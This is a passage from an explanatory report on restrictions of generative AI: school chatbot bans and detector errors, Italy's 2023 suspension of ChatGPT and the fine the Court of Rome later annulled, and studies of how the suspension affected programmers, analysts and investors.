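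Intelligibberish dates that analysis to 2026, but the figures probably come from a 2023 study, so they may not describe current detectors. They still illustrate how many accusations can be false. Suppose students hand in 100 essays, 20 of them written by a chatbot, and a detector catches 16 of the 20. At a false positive rate of 5.1 percent, it also flags about four of the 80 essays that students wrote themselves, so one accusation in five is false. At 61.3 percent, it flags 49 of those 80, and three-quarters of the accusations are false.

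Black students were more than twice as likely as white or Latino students to have had their work wrongly flagged, according to the blogger mguhlin's summary of Common Sense Media's 2024 research.

A false accusation of AI use can harm a student. New York's September announcement set no new penalties, but education department officials have said that AI use should carry the same consequences as plagiarism, which range from a meeting with parents to suspension. *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms* (Gould, 2026) reports Sika Agbkou's account of being accused two years earlier. Agbkou, a 16-year-old in New York, said her father had to show the teacher her essay's editing history in Google Docs to prove she had written it. She said she had given the teacher no reason to distrust her. Several students told Gould that trust between teachers and students had declined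 since ChatGPT appeared.

An editing history is better evidence than a detector's score, but a student can fake one by typing out a chatbot's answer. Supervised writing or a conversation about the essay would be harder to fake. A school psychology researcher who surveyed 303 school staff in Wisconsin argued in Fortune (2026) that schools should look for evidence that students learned, as well as asking whether they cheated.

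### Compliance since September 2026

Neither New York nor Los Angeles appears to have published figures on compliance with its new restrictions. The most detailed account from New York, Gould's article of 8 October, is mainly about staff. Students had caught teachers and administrators using AI for slideshows, quizzes, posters and a schoolwide email. One student said the captions in a health class slideshow on reproduction were "genuine gibberish". Another school put up a large AI-generated picture of its mascot and took it down after students signed a protest note.

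Gould judged that these uses appeared to comply with the policy's wording, which lets teachers plan lessons with AI. The students complained that teachers were using a technology forbidden to pupils. The students Gould named belonged to groups that campaign on the issue. They were also in high school, so their accounts provide little evidence about the younger children whom the moratorium mainly covers. The education department said it would look into any allegation that a teacher had broken the rules.

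Samuels, the chancellor, acknowledged in September that schools might have AI tools beyond the 38 programs on the city's list, particularly as companies add features through updates. Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, objected that the policy could leave individual teachers to police software. Samuels also promised clearer "detection mechanisms" for cheating and asked parents to help prevent AI use at home.

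Parents may not be able to help much, because many do not know how often their children use AI for schoolwork. In the University of Southern California survey, 26 percent of teens used AI for schoolwork several times a week or more, but only 9 percent of teens' parents thought their child used it regularly.

LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) reports mixed reactions to the restriction among experts and students in Los Angeles, but these reactions don't show whether students followed it.

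Phones are the easiest way around a school filter, and research on phone bans gives some reason to expect compliance to weaken. *Cellphone ban enforcement may be waning over school year* (Modan, 2026) reports Brookings Institution findings that enforcement may fade over the school year as students find workarounds and teachers become less vigilant. In the Fordham survey, one in three students at schools with a full phone ban still used social media daily, some perhaps on school laptops.

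### How to measure the effect of a ban

A difference-in-differences study could separate the effect of a ban from the general rise in AI use by comparing the change in chatbot use in a district that adopts a ban with the change in similar districts that do not. Suppose the share of students who use a chatbot in class each week falls from 40 to 30 percent in Los Angeles but rises from 40 to 45 percent in similar California districts. The estimated effect of the ban is a fall of 15 percentage points, because use in Los Angeles would presumably have risen by five points without it.

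The estimate depends on that last assumption, which researchers could check by seeing whether use had moved in parallel before the ban. They would also need to ask separately about school devices, phones at school and use at home, so that a shift from one to another did not look like a fall. Anonymous questions would encourage honest answers. Researchers could also give half the students a list of harmless activities and the other half the same list plus forbidden AI use, then ask only how many items apply. The difference between the two averages gives the share who broke the rule, without any student having to admit it.

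Los Angeles would suit such a study fairly well, because its restriction surprised even school board members, so students had little chance to change their habits in advance. But the surprise also means researchers probably had no time to survey students beforehand. Existing national surveys can't replace that missing data, since a sample of about 1,000 US teens would include only a handful from Los Angeles. If either city lets its moratorium expire in 2027, researchers could survey students in the spring before the restriction ends and again a year later, in that city and in districts whose rules stay the same.

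## How Italy suspended ChatGPT and what got it restored

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, closed ChatGPT to the whole country with a single order against OpenAI, whereas school filters blocked only particular devices and placed no duty on the company. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which concluded its investigation.

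### The urgent order

The case began on 20 March 2023, when a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations for up to nine hours. It could also expose the names, email addresses and partial card details of some subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. OpenAI counted 440 people in Italy who might have been affected. It reported the leak to Ireland's data protection authority on 23 March and emailed those users the next day, but it did not notify Italy's authority, the Garante, which learned of the leak from the press.

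The Garante opened an inquiry on its own initiative and looked well beyond the leak. Its urgent order of 30 March (Garante Privacy, 2023) was based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, and on four objections to how ChatGPT worked. The order did not list the leak among its reasons.

The first was that OpenAI had not told users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it did with that data. The second was that, according to the Garante, OpenAI had no appropriate legal basis for collecting personal data to train the models behind ChatGPT. Under the GDPR, a company may process personal data only on one of six grounds, which include consent, the performance of a contract and the company's "legitimate interest".

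The Garante also objected that ChatGPT's statements about people were not always true, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. Finally, OpenAI's terms limited the service to people aged 13 and over, but the company did not check users' ages, so younger children could receive answers unsuited to their development.

The GDPR allows a national authority to limit a company's use of personal data, temporarily or permanently, or even ban it. The Garante's president used this power in an emergency order. Il Foglio (2023) explained that the order would lapse unless the authority's four-member board confirmed it within a month.

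If OpenAI disobeyed, it risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. The company had only begun selling ChatGPT subscriptions that February, so the maximum was probably €20 million. The order also cited criminal penalties under Italy's privacy code, which are three months to two years in prison according to a translator's note. OpenAI had 20 days to tell the Garante what it had done to comply.

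### How OpenAI carried out the order

The Garante addressed the order to OpenAI as the "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. The order did not bind users, so a person who reached the chatbot through a VPN was not disobeying it.

The order told OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy and did not mention closing a website. But ChatGPT has to process whatever a user types, along with the user's account details, so in practice OpenAI could comply only by shutting out users in Italy, which it did with a geoblock. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government and would stop offering ChatGPT in Italy immediately, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

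Read literally, the order required more than a geoblock. It covered all personal data of people in Italy, including people who had never used ChatGPT but whose details OpenAI had collected from the web. Blocking Italian visitors did not affect data that OpenAI had already used to train its models, which continued to answer users in other countries. The Garante seems to have accepted the geoblock anyway, since it did not accuse OpenAI of breaching the March order when it fined the company the following year.

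The order named only OpenAI and ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available in Italy, as did rival chatbots. Some of the Garante's objections, especially those about training data, might have applied to these products too, but the Garante had not ordered their makers to do anything.

### The conditions and OpenAI's response

On 3 April OpenAI offered to meet the Garante, and two days later its top managers spoke to the Garante's board by video. In letters on 6 and 7 April the company promised to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the order. OpenAI later said that these talks had produced a letter of commitments, which led to the Garante's second order on 11 April. The conditions in that order therefore came partly from OpenAI.

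On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the seven requirements for ChatGPT's return. The second order also set two other requirements, with later deadlines.

| What the Garante required | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it uses their data for training | 30 April | Published an explanation in its privacy policy and help center |
| Let people, including non-users, object to training on data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Added an online form for objections and deletion requests |
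| Let people have false statements about them corrected, or their data erased if correction is impossible | 30 April | Accepted requests by email or form, but said it was still researching correction |
| Show the privacy notice before registration, and to existing users when they return | 30 April | Put links on the home, login and registration pages, and in a window for returning users |
| Stop citing a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and choose consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
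| Let users object to training on their conversations | 30 April | Offered an opt-out form |
| Exclude minors on the basis of the age they state | 30 April | Refused under-13s, and admitted those aged 13 to 17 who said a parent had agreed |
| Plan and introduce a system that verifies age | 31 May for the plan, 30 September for its introduction | Proposed several methods in May and chose an outside age-checking company in September |
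| Run an information campaign in all the main media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran newspaper items and a web page without first agreeing the content |

Some of these changes built on options OpenAI already offered. Users had been able to opt out of training by contacting the company since ChatGPT's launch, and through an online form since February 2023. People who did not use ChatGPT gained a new right to object, which OpenAI acknowledged at a 2024 hearing it had introduced after the Garante intervened. The suspension probably made the most difference to these people, since they had never accepted OpenAI's terms and most had no reason to know the company held data about them.

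OpenAI also applied the changes to its service across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

### What was still unresolved on 28 April

The age gate was weaker than the one the Garante had described. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), a press release from 12 April, said that people registering from Italy would have to declare that they were over 18. OpenAI's version let teenagers in if they said a parent had consented. It also relied on the date of birth the user typed, so a 12-year-old could get past it by lying. The Garante allowed ChatGPT to return anyway, and in 2024 it counted the gate in OpenAI's favor when it set the fine.

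In May OpenAI proposed five methods for a stronger age check, including credit cards and Italy's public digital identity system. The Garante replied that the choice was up to the company. In September OpenAI picked Yoti, a company that could check an identity document or estimate a user's age from a selfie. The estimates were off by an average of 1.79 years, which is a large error when the purpose is to tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old. After a short trial, OpenAI added a third option in which the user authorizes a temporary card charge of 30 pence.

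Accuracy was harder to fix. A language model produces text from patterns it has learned rather than looking up a person's record, so there is no single entry for OpenAI to correct. The company told the Garante that it tried to remove errors through further training and, where that failed, blocked the person's details from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. The Garante wrote in its 2024 decision that the problem was far from solved.

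The information campaign went worst. On 15 May OpenAI reported that *La Repubblica* had published an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and that the company had bought space in that paper and in *La Stampa*. It also offered to make an educational video with the Garante. Three days later the Garante objected strongly that OpenAI had gone ahead without consulting it. OpenAI then proposed messages on national radio and television, but in June the Garante judged the plans below expectations and refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

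OpenAI later blamed a misunderstanding and said that it had no marketing department at the time and had been given little more than a month. These are reasonable excuses for a clumsy campaign, but they don't explain why the company didn't get the content agreed first, as the order clearly required.

### Whether the Garante reversed itself

Some legal commentators described the end of the ban as a change of mind, which fits poorly with the changes by OpenAI that they also listed. *At the speed of AI* (2023), an article by the law firm Lewis Silkin, called it a "U-turn", and Privacy Laws & Business wrote that the regulator had "overturned" its ban.

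The Garante had set its terms in the April order and had kept the right to intervene again if OpenAI's changes proved inadequate. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that when ChatGPT returned, the authority said it was acting on OpenAI's account of those changes. It welcomed the company's "steps forward" and continued its investigation, now alongside a task force of European regulators.

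Unlike Italy, New York did not require OpenAI to change anything when it reversed its ban three weeks later. The Garante never withdrew its objections, and it later fined the company over most of them.

But the Garante did settle for less than it first demanded. In March it found that OpenAI had no appropriate legal basis for training, and in April it let the company name one and put off deciding whether that basis was valid. It also let the service return with no solution to the accuracy problem and only a self-declared age check. *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* (Chan, 2023) is therefore a more accurate description than "U-turn", but it overstates how fully OpenAI complied.

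How much the suspension achieved is debatable. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits it with a privacy notice, an opt-out and age verification within weeks, and argues that OpenAI made these changes because a regulator forced it to. This argument is convincing for non-users' rights and age checks, although OpenAI had only an age gate in April and added verification in the autumn.

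OpenAI had begun other work before the suspension. On 11 January 2023, its lawyers started documenting a legal basis for training, and they finished a first draft on 24 February. The company revised its privacy policy on 14 March. Some improvements would probably have come without the suspension, but more slowly.

### The fine

The investigation continued for another year and a half. The Garante sent OpenAI questions in April and October 2023, brought formal charges in January 2024 and held a hearing that April. It decided the case on 2 November 2024 and announced a fine of €15 million on 20 December.

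OpenAI's main defense was that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview and had not expected a mass consumer service. It argued that the GDPR applied only once people in the EU had discovered the chatbot and begun using it. The Garante replied that the GDPR applied because OpenAI had decided to offer the service, which was open to people in the EU from the first day. A company had to comply before it began processing personal data, whether or not its product succeeded. The Garante's position is stronger, because under OpenAI's argument nobody could say when the law began to apply.

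The Garante divided the fine into three parts:

| Infringement | Amount |
|---|---|
| No documented legal basis at launch, poor information and no age checks | €9,000,000 |
| Failure to run the information campaign as ordered | €5,680,000 |
| Failure to report the leak of 20 March 2023 to the Garante | €320,000 |

OpenAI's failed publicity campaign cost it nearly 18 times as much as its failure to report the leak that had started the case. The Garante treated the failure to report as minor because the leak affected few people and OpenAI had fixed the fault quickly. It treated the campaign failure as serious because OpenAI had disobeyed a direct order on which ChatGPT's return had depended. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, on television, in newspapers and on the internet.

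ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported the Garante's finding that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis". The detailed decision made a narrower finding, that OpenAI could not prove it had identified a legal basis before it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The Garante left the Irish authority to decide whether legitimate interest, the basis OpenAI had since chosen, was valid, so the fine did not establish that training on personal data from the web is illegal in Europe.

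### Why the court annulled it

The Garante passed some questions to Ireland because of a GDPR rule known as the one-stop shop. When a company has its only or main European base in one EU country but its use of data affects people in several, that country's authority takes the lead. If a company has no base in the EU, every national authority can act against it on its own territory. OpenAI had no EU base in March 2023, so Italy could suspend ChatGPT without consulting anyone.

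OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak, but the Irish authority did not recognize it as the company's European base until 15 February 2024. By then the Garante had brought its charges. It sent the Irish authority the infringements it considered ongoing, such as ChatGPT's inaccurate statements about people, and kept those it considered complete before 15 February.

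OpenAI challenged the fine and the new campaign on ten grounds. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the decision on the first ground alone, that the Garante no longer had the power to make it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The judge, Damiana Colla, relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. According to that opinion, when a company sets up its first base in the EU, pending cases against it move to the authority in that country, unless the authority handling them has already reached a final decision.

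The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing infringements, because the board had written that its opinion concerned "mainly" those. The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court also objected to making an authority's powers depend on the type of infringement. A court would then have to examine the company's conduct before deciding which authority had the power to do so. Other national authorities that had opened cases against OpenAI had already sent their files to Ireland.

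OpenAI seems never to have paid the fine. In March 2025 the court suspended it on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount, and the final judgment cancelled the guarantee, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. It also did not annul the 2023 suspension, which OpenAI had not asked it to review, and it accepted that the Garante had acted lawfully in bringing charges in January 2024. The day after the judgment, the Garante had not yet seen the court's reasons and could not say whether it would appeal. No appeal appears to have been reported since. Ireland may take up the remaining questions, but the Rome judgment sets no timetable for doing so. As of March 2026, no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

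The suspension, which the Garante adopted in a day, changed OpenAI's product more than the fine did after a 19-month investigation. The Garante would find it harder to repeat the suspension now that OpenAI has a recognized base in Ireland, because it would normally have to leave the case to its Irish counterpart. The GDPR still lets a national authority take provisional measures on its own in exceptional cases, when people's rights need urgent protection.

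### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Garante used the same power against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose chatbot had quickly become popular. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante rejected this and ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

In March 2026 the Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as "continuing", and there is no known sign that the Garante has lifted it since. OpenAI wanted to return to Italy and was setting up a European subsidiary, so it had good reason to accept conditions. A company that denies that the law applies to it has given the regulator little to negotiate over.

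The effect of the DeepSeek ban is less clear. The Forum considers the service "effectively excluded from the Italian market", but gives no figures for how many people there still use it. The order also doesn't bind other companies, which can offer DeepSeek's models from their own servers because DeepSeek publishes the weights, the numbers a computer needs to run them. The ChatGPT suspension did not have this gap, because OpenAI kept the models on servers it controlled or rented and could itself block access from a whole country.

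## What people in Italy did while ChatGPT was blocked

For four weeks in spring 2023, people in Italy lost ordinary access to ChatGPT while people in nearby countries kept it. Economists used this difference to estimate how much ChatGPT mattered to programmers, financial analysts and investors. Their findings conflict, and all of them are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many Italians kept using ChatGPT through VPNs and other workarounds.

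### Why economists studied the suspension

A tool's effect on its users is usually hard to measure because people choose whether to adopt it. Programmers who adopt a chatbot early may be more skilled or ambitious than their peers, and might have produced more than them even without it. The suspension took ChatGPT away from everyone in Italy at once, whatever their skill. That made it a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that affects one group but not a similar one, which lets researchers compare the two. The Garante acted because of privacy concerns, not because of anything happening in Italian companies, and it gave no warning, so people had no time to prepare.

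Most of the studies use difference-in-differences, comparing the change in Italy with the change in other European countries. This method assumes that the countries would have followed parallel trends without the block. Easter fell on 9 April that year, so differences in how countries take their holidays could easily violate that assumption.

### The claim that programmers' output halved

The earliest study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* by Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), appeared on 20 April, before ChatGPT returned. The two Monash University economists used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, to follow 1,786 users in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France. They concluded that the output of Italian developers fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days of the suspension and then recovered.

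That figure refers only to releases, which are packaged versions of a program that other people can download. Releases are rare. Users who named an employer or other organization on their profile had, on average, a 2.4 percent chance of making at least one on a given day. On 3 and 4 April, the first Monday and Tuesday of the suspension, that chance fell by an estimated 1.2 percentage points, half of that average.

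The same users' total GitHub activity did not change significantly, nor did two broader measures of their output. Users who named no organization showed no significant change on any measure. On 5, 6 and 11 April, the estimated effect on releases had shrunk to 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero.

The headline result rests on very few people. About 965 of the Italian users named an organization, so roughly 23 of them would normally make a release on a given day. The estimated effect is about 12 fewer a day for two days, and the margin of error allows a fall of anywhere from about 10 to about 90 percent. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures on two groups of users, and only one of the eight results for those two days was significant. Eight independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time.

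The researchers also checked activities that ChatGPT could not help with, such as adding a member to a project, and found no change in Italy. They explained the drop by suggesting that people lost working time looking for ways around the block and then found them. This fits the quick recovery but not the kind of user affected. People with an employer are the most likely to work on a network that forbids VPNs, so their output should have recovered more slowly. They had also had a weekend to find a workaround before Monday morning.

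### The authors' revised finding

In June 2024 the same economists replaced their paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. It compared four working days before the block (27–30 March) with four after it began (3–6 April). They found no significant effect on the quantity or quality of output for Italian users as a whole, and no longer found that output had halved. Their main results also no longer treated releases as a separate measure.

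The effects differed with experience. Users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later became more likely to produce something on a given day. The chance rose by about 0.019, or 8 percent, from an average of 0.234. Project owners also accepted more of the changes these users proposed. Users who had joined earlier produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues (reported bugs or requests). Their daily chance of closing one fell by about 0.008 from an average of 0.020.

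The rise in accepted changes remained clear after Kreitmeir and Raschky corrected for the number of tests they had run. The rise in newer users' output no longer met the 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, and the fall in issues closed by experienced users had not met it even before the correction.

The authors suggest that ChatGPT was giving inexperienced programmers faulty code that took time to find and fix. They cite a study in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. They say the chatbot may also have simply been a distraction. Newer users may instead have spent more time on GitHub that week. The authors say that working hours do not explain their results, but an estimate in their appendix shows newer users' hours rising by 0.13 a day from an average of 0.85. They inferred those hours from the timing of the same activity, so it is hard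 to tell whether people worked longer or got more done.

The revised paper keeps the 2023 version's warning that getting round sudden bans will "negatively impact productivity in professions that rely on the banned technology". This fits poorly with the revised finding that newer programmers did better without ChatGPT. Monash University's project page, *The heterogeneous productivity effects of generative AI*, gives only the revised finding, so the 50 percent figure no longer represents the researchers' view.

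### A study of the full four weeks

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found that losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' output, especially among novices. They tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the suspension to four weeks after it ended. They matched Italian users with French and Portuguese users who had similar profiles, past activity and programming languages. They measured productivity by adding up new projects, saved changes to code and changes proposed to other people's projects. Saved changes made up about 90 percent of the total.

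The productivity of GitHub users in Italy fell by an estimated 6.4 percent during the suspension, with a likely range of about 2 to 10 percent, and returned to normal afterwards. It fell by 15.2 percent among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently. The changes for more experienced users were not statistically significant. Italian users also took up 8.4 percent fewer programming languages that were new to them, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

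The 6.4 percent is an average of weeks that varied widely. Italian productivity was about 8 percent lower than expected in the first week, 3 percent lower in the second, less than 1 percent lower in the third and 7 percent lower in the fourth. The fourth week included 25 April, a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. The authors adjusted for the number of working days but could not adjust for people who also took the Monday off to make a long weekend.

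Two other results from Bonabi and colleagues do not fit easily with the view that people simply did worse without ChatGPT and better with it. In the month after ChatGPT returned, novices' productivity was still about 8.5 percent below its earlier level. The researchers see this as lasting disruption, but something else may have been holding back new Italian users that spring. Knowledge sharing, which they measured through code reviews, bug reports and discussions, did not change significantly during the suspension, then rose to 9.6 percent above its earlier level afterward. They attribute the rise to ChatGPT, although Italians also had it before the suspension.

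| Study | Users | Compared with | Period during the suspension | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 8,193 | Austria and France | 3–4 April | Chance of a release down about 50%, only for users naming an organization |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France and Spain | 3–6 April | No significant overall effect; newer users produced more |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France and Portugal | All four weeks | Productivity down 6.4%; novices down 15.2% |

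### Why the GitHub studies disagree

Bonabi and colleagues' own results make their explanation for the disagreement unconvincing. They argue that a study of a few days will miss much of a software project's cycle of design, coding, testing and feedback. But when they used only the first week of the suspension, which includes all the days in the 2024 paper, productivity fell by 8.7 percent, more than the average for the whole month.

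How the researchers measured output probably matters more. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a user produced anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much. If a programmer saves six changes instead of ten, the 2024 paper's main data show no difference, while the 2025 paper's show a 40 percent fall. The 2025 method also gives more weight to prolific users. But the choice of measure doesn't fully explain the difference between the papers, because Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they used counts.

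The studies also use different baselines. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the suspension with a single earlier week, so anything unusual about that week affects the result. The first week of April was also the run-up to Easter, when many people in Spain take time off, and lower activity in Spain would make activity in Italy look relatively high. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested for this fairly thoroughly. Their results held when they left out each comparison country in turn, and they found no similar pattern in the same week before Easter in 2022.

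Both papers' overall estimates are compatible with a small loss, since the 2024 paper's margin of error for all users runs from a fall of about 4 percent to a rise of about 9 percent. The results for less experienced users are much harder to reconcile, because these users produced about 8 percent more in one paper and 15 percent less in the other. This may be partly because the papers define the group differently. In the 2024 paper it is the newer half of users, some of whom had been on GitHub for six years, and in the 2025 paper it is the newest quarter.

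Bonabi and colleagues have the stronger design, mainly because their baseline is longer. A modest fall in output therefore seems more likely than none, but the effect on novices is unsettled. Both papers cover only public projects, many of them written by volunteers, so neither can show what happened to the private code that most software companies write.

### Stock prices and financial analysts

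Investors' reactions offer another way to estimate what the suspension cost. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a working paper by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe. It then divided industries by whether ChatGPT could do or assist with much of their work, as it could in information and professional services.

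Shares in the exposed Italian companies did 8.7 percent worse during the suspension than expected from a comparison with other companies. Over half of that gap came from elsewhere in Europe, where exposed companies' shares gained 4.7 percentage points relative to those of less exposed companies. In Italy, they lost about 4 points by the same measure. The Italian stock market as a whole did not move significantly.

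A loss of nearly 9 percent is too large to reflect four weeks without a chatbot. Suppose a company's shares cost 15 times its annual profit. A month with no profit at all would reduce its market value by a twelfth of a year's profit, or about 0.6 percent. Investors must have expected further trouble from regulators, or something unrelated must have affected these companies. The shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. The paper suggests that the suspension had damaged investors' confidence, but an unrelated cause could produce the same pattern.

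Bertomeu and colleagues' evidence on financial analysts, who publish forecasts of companies' earnings, is more useful here because it concerns people's own work. They compared analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian company, so that news about the company would affect both groups alike. During the suspension, the analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than those abroad. The sample included only 177 analysts, about a third of them in Italy.

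The team later tested whether analysts' reports looked AI-written. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Journal of Accounting and Economics*), reports that signs of AI use fell among analysts in Italy during the suspension and that forecasts became less accurate. The abstract no longer mentions the stock-price result. AI-text detectors often misjudge individual documents, but a steady error rate matters less when comparing group averages.

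None of the other studies looked at whether AI use itself changed. The result suggests that the block stopped some professionals from using ChatGPT. The 2023 working paper gives plausible reasons why staff at listed companies might not have used a VPN, which can slow the connection and may break company security rules. Many programmers who contribute to public projects work for themselves or for smaller firms with fewer restrictions.

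### VPNs, Tor and other chatbots

The simplest way round OpenAI's geoblock was to use a VPN set to another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures on VPN use, so they studied Google searches about VPNs. Google publishes these as an index, in which the busiest day in a given place and period scores 100. To estimate how the index would have moved without the suspension, they built an artificial Italy from other EU countries' data. On Monday 3 April, the real index was 52.2 points above the artificial one. The gap faded over the next three days and averaged 20.6 points for the week.

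The index shows only that interest in VPNs was far above its usual level. The papers describe this as a rise of 52.2 percentage points in the share of searches, which could be misread as meaning that half of all Italian searches were about VPNs. It is unclear why interest faded. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that people stopped searching once they had found a working VPN, but people who gave up would have stopped too.

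Tor is a free network that hides a user's location by passing traffic through several volunteer-run computers called relays. Ordinary use of Tor in Italy did not change, but the number of people who connected through bridges, which are relays not on Tor's public list, rose by about 9 percent over the week.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that people chose bridges to make ChatGPT less likely to block them. This is doubtful, because a bridge hides only the start of the route. That helps where a government or internet provider blocks Tor, but a website can still recognize Tor traffic by the address of the last relay, which Tor lists publicly. A bridge would have been no better than ordinary Tor for reaching ChatGPT. Some Italians may not have known that, or the rise in bridge use may have had nothing to do with the suspension.

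VPN sellers published more dramatic numbers. S News' *400% increase in VPN downloads in Italy after ChatGPT block* reports figures from one of them, AtlasVPN, which had an obvious interest in showing that people needed its product. By its count, Italians installed the ten leading VPN apps an average of about 4,213 times a day in March. Installations were 121 percent above that average on the day OpenAI announced the geoblock, 404 percent above on 1 April, 359 percent on 2 April and 270 percent on 3 April.

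Taken at face value, these figures imply about 49,000 extra VPN installations over four days, equal to less than 3 percent of the 1.8 million people who used ChatGPT in Italy that March. The number of people who got around the block could be higher or lower, because this count leaves out people who already had a VPN, used one built into their browser or installed one later, and includes people who never reached ChatGPT. AtlasVPN warned that accounts first registered in Italy might not work through a VPN, so users might have to open new ones.

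*Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024) analyzed 15,005 Italian-language posts on X, formerly Twitter, from 24 March to 4 May. Negative posts rose from 34 percent of the total in the week before the suspension to 61 percent during it. The paper concludes that such bans are likely to be unpopular and ineffective.

The researchers' evidence that the suspension was unpopular is reasonable, at least for people who post on X, but their evidence that it was ineffective is thin. In a random sample of 750 posts, 17 explained how to use a VPN to reach ChatGPT, 14 came from people who said they were using one, and 11 advertised other chatbots. Those 14 posts are less than 2 percent of the sample, and even that share is probably inflated, because the researchers had selected posts containing any of ten keywords, including "VPN". Some supporters of the suspension complained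 that it was driving people to insecure VPNs and so putting their privacy at greater risk.

Switching to another chatbot required no VPN, but researchers disagree about which ones Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that two rivals, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard, were accessible. Bonabi and colleagues say that no general-purpose alternative was publicly available, noting that Bard reached Europe in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. Bonabi and colleagues seem to be right about Bard and Claude but wrong that there were no alternatives. Bolici and colleagues list "pizzagpt", the name of an Italian chatbot website, among the fastest-growing searches linked to ChatGPT.

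Programmers could also switch to GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that stayed available throughout the block. To test whether they did, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it did not. Productivity fell by 5.2 percent in the supported languages and by 8.5 percent in the others. They concluded that few people had switched. But switching would make productivity fall less in the supported languages, as it did, and the estimates are too imprecise to show whether many programmers switched.

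### Why the share who got round the block is unknown

None of this evidence shows what share of ChatGPT's Italian users kept their access. One person can make many searches, and someone may install a VPN to watch foreign television. People who post about a workaround are not typical of those who use one.

To calculate what share of users in Italy got around the block, researchers would need to know how many people there reached ChatGPT during the suspension and how many would have used it without the block. OpenAI could have made a rough estimate by counting accounts with Italian phone numbers that connected from foreign IP addresses, but it does not appear to have published one. A survey of Italian users in May 2023, while their memories were fresh, would also have helped.

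The missing number affects every estimate of what the suspension did to people's work. If some Italian programmers kept using ChatGPT, the studies averaged people who had lost it with people who had not, and so understated the loss. If *c* is the share of users who circumvented the block, then:

measured effect = (1 − *c*) × true effect

The true effect here is the average change among people who really lost access. Suppose *c* is 0.3. Of every 100 programmers, 30 lose nothing and 70 experience the full effect, so the average is 70 percent of the true figure. Bonabi and colleagues measured a fall of 6.4 percent, and dividing that by 0.7 gives a true fall of about 9.1 percent. The answer depends heavily on *c*:

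| Share who circumvented (*c*) | True fall implied by a measured 6.4% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 7.1% |
| 0.3 | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 12.8% |
| 0.8 | 32% |

Bonabi and colleagues tried to limit this problem by looking only at the first week, when they thought few people would have had time to set up a VPN. The other evidence suggests that people acted faster. AtlasVPN's installation counts peaked on the Saturday, and search interest was already fading after Monday. If most people who wanted a VPN had one by then, restricting the data to the first week does little to reduce the problem.

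The formula also counts people who used a VPN as having lost nothing, though they spent time setting it up, and it assumes that without one they would have lost as much as everyone else. But people who depended heavily on ChatGPT had the most reason to get around the block, so those who stayed blocked were probably the ones who needed it least. Even a corrected figure may therefore understate how much heavy users would have lost if they had stayed blocked.

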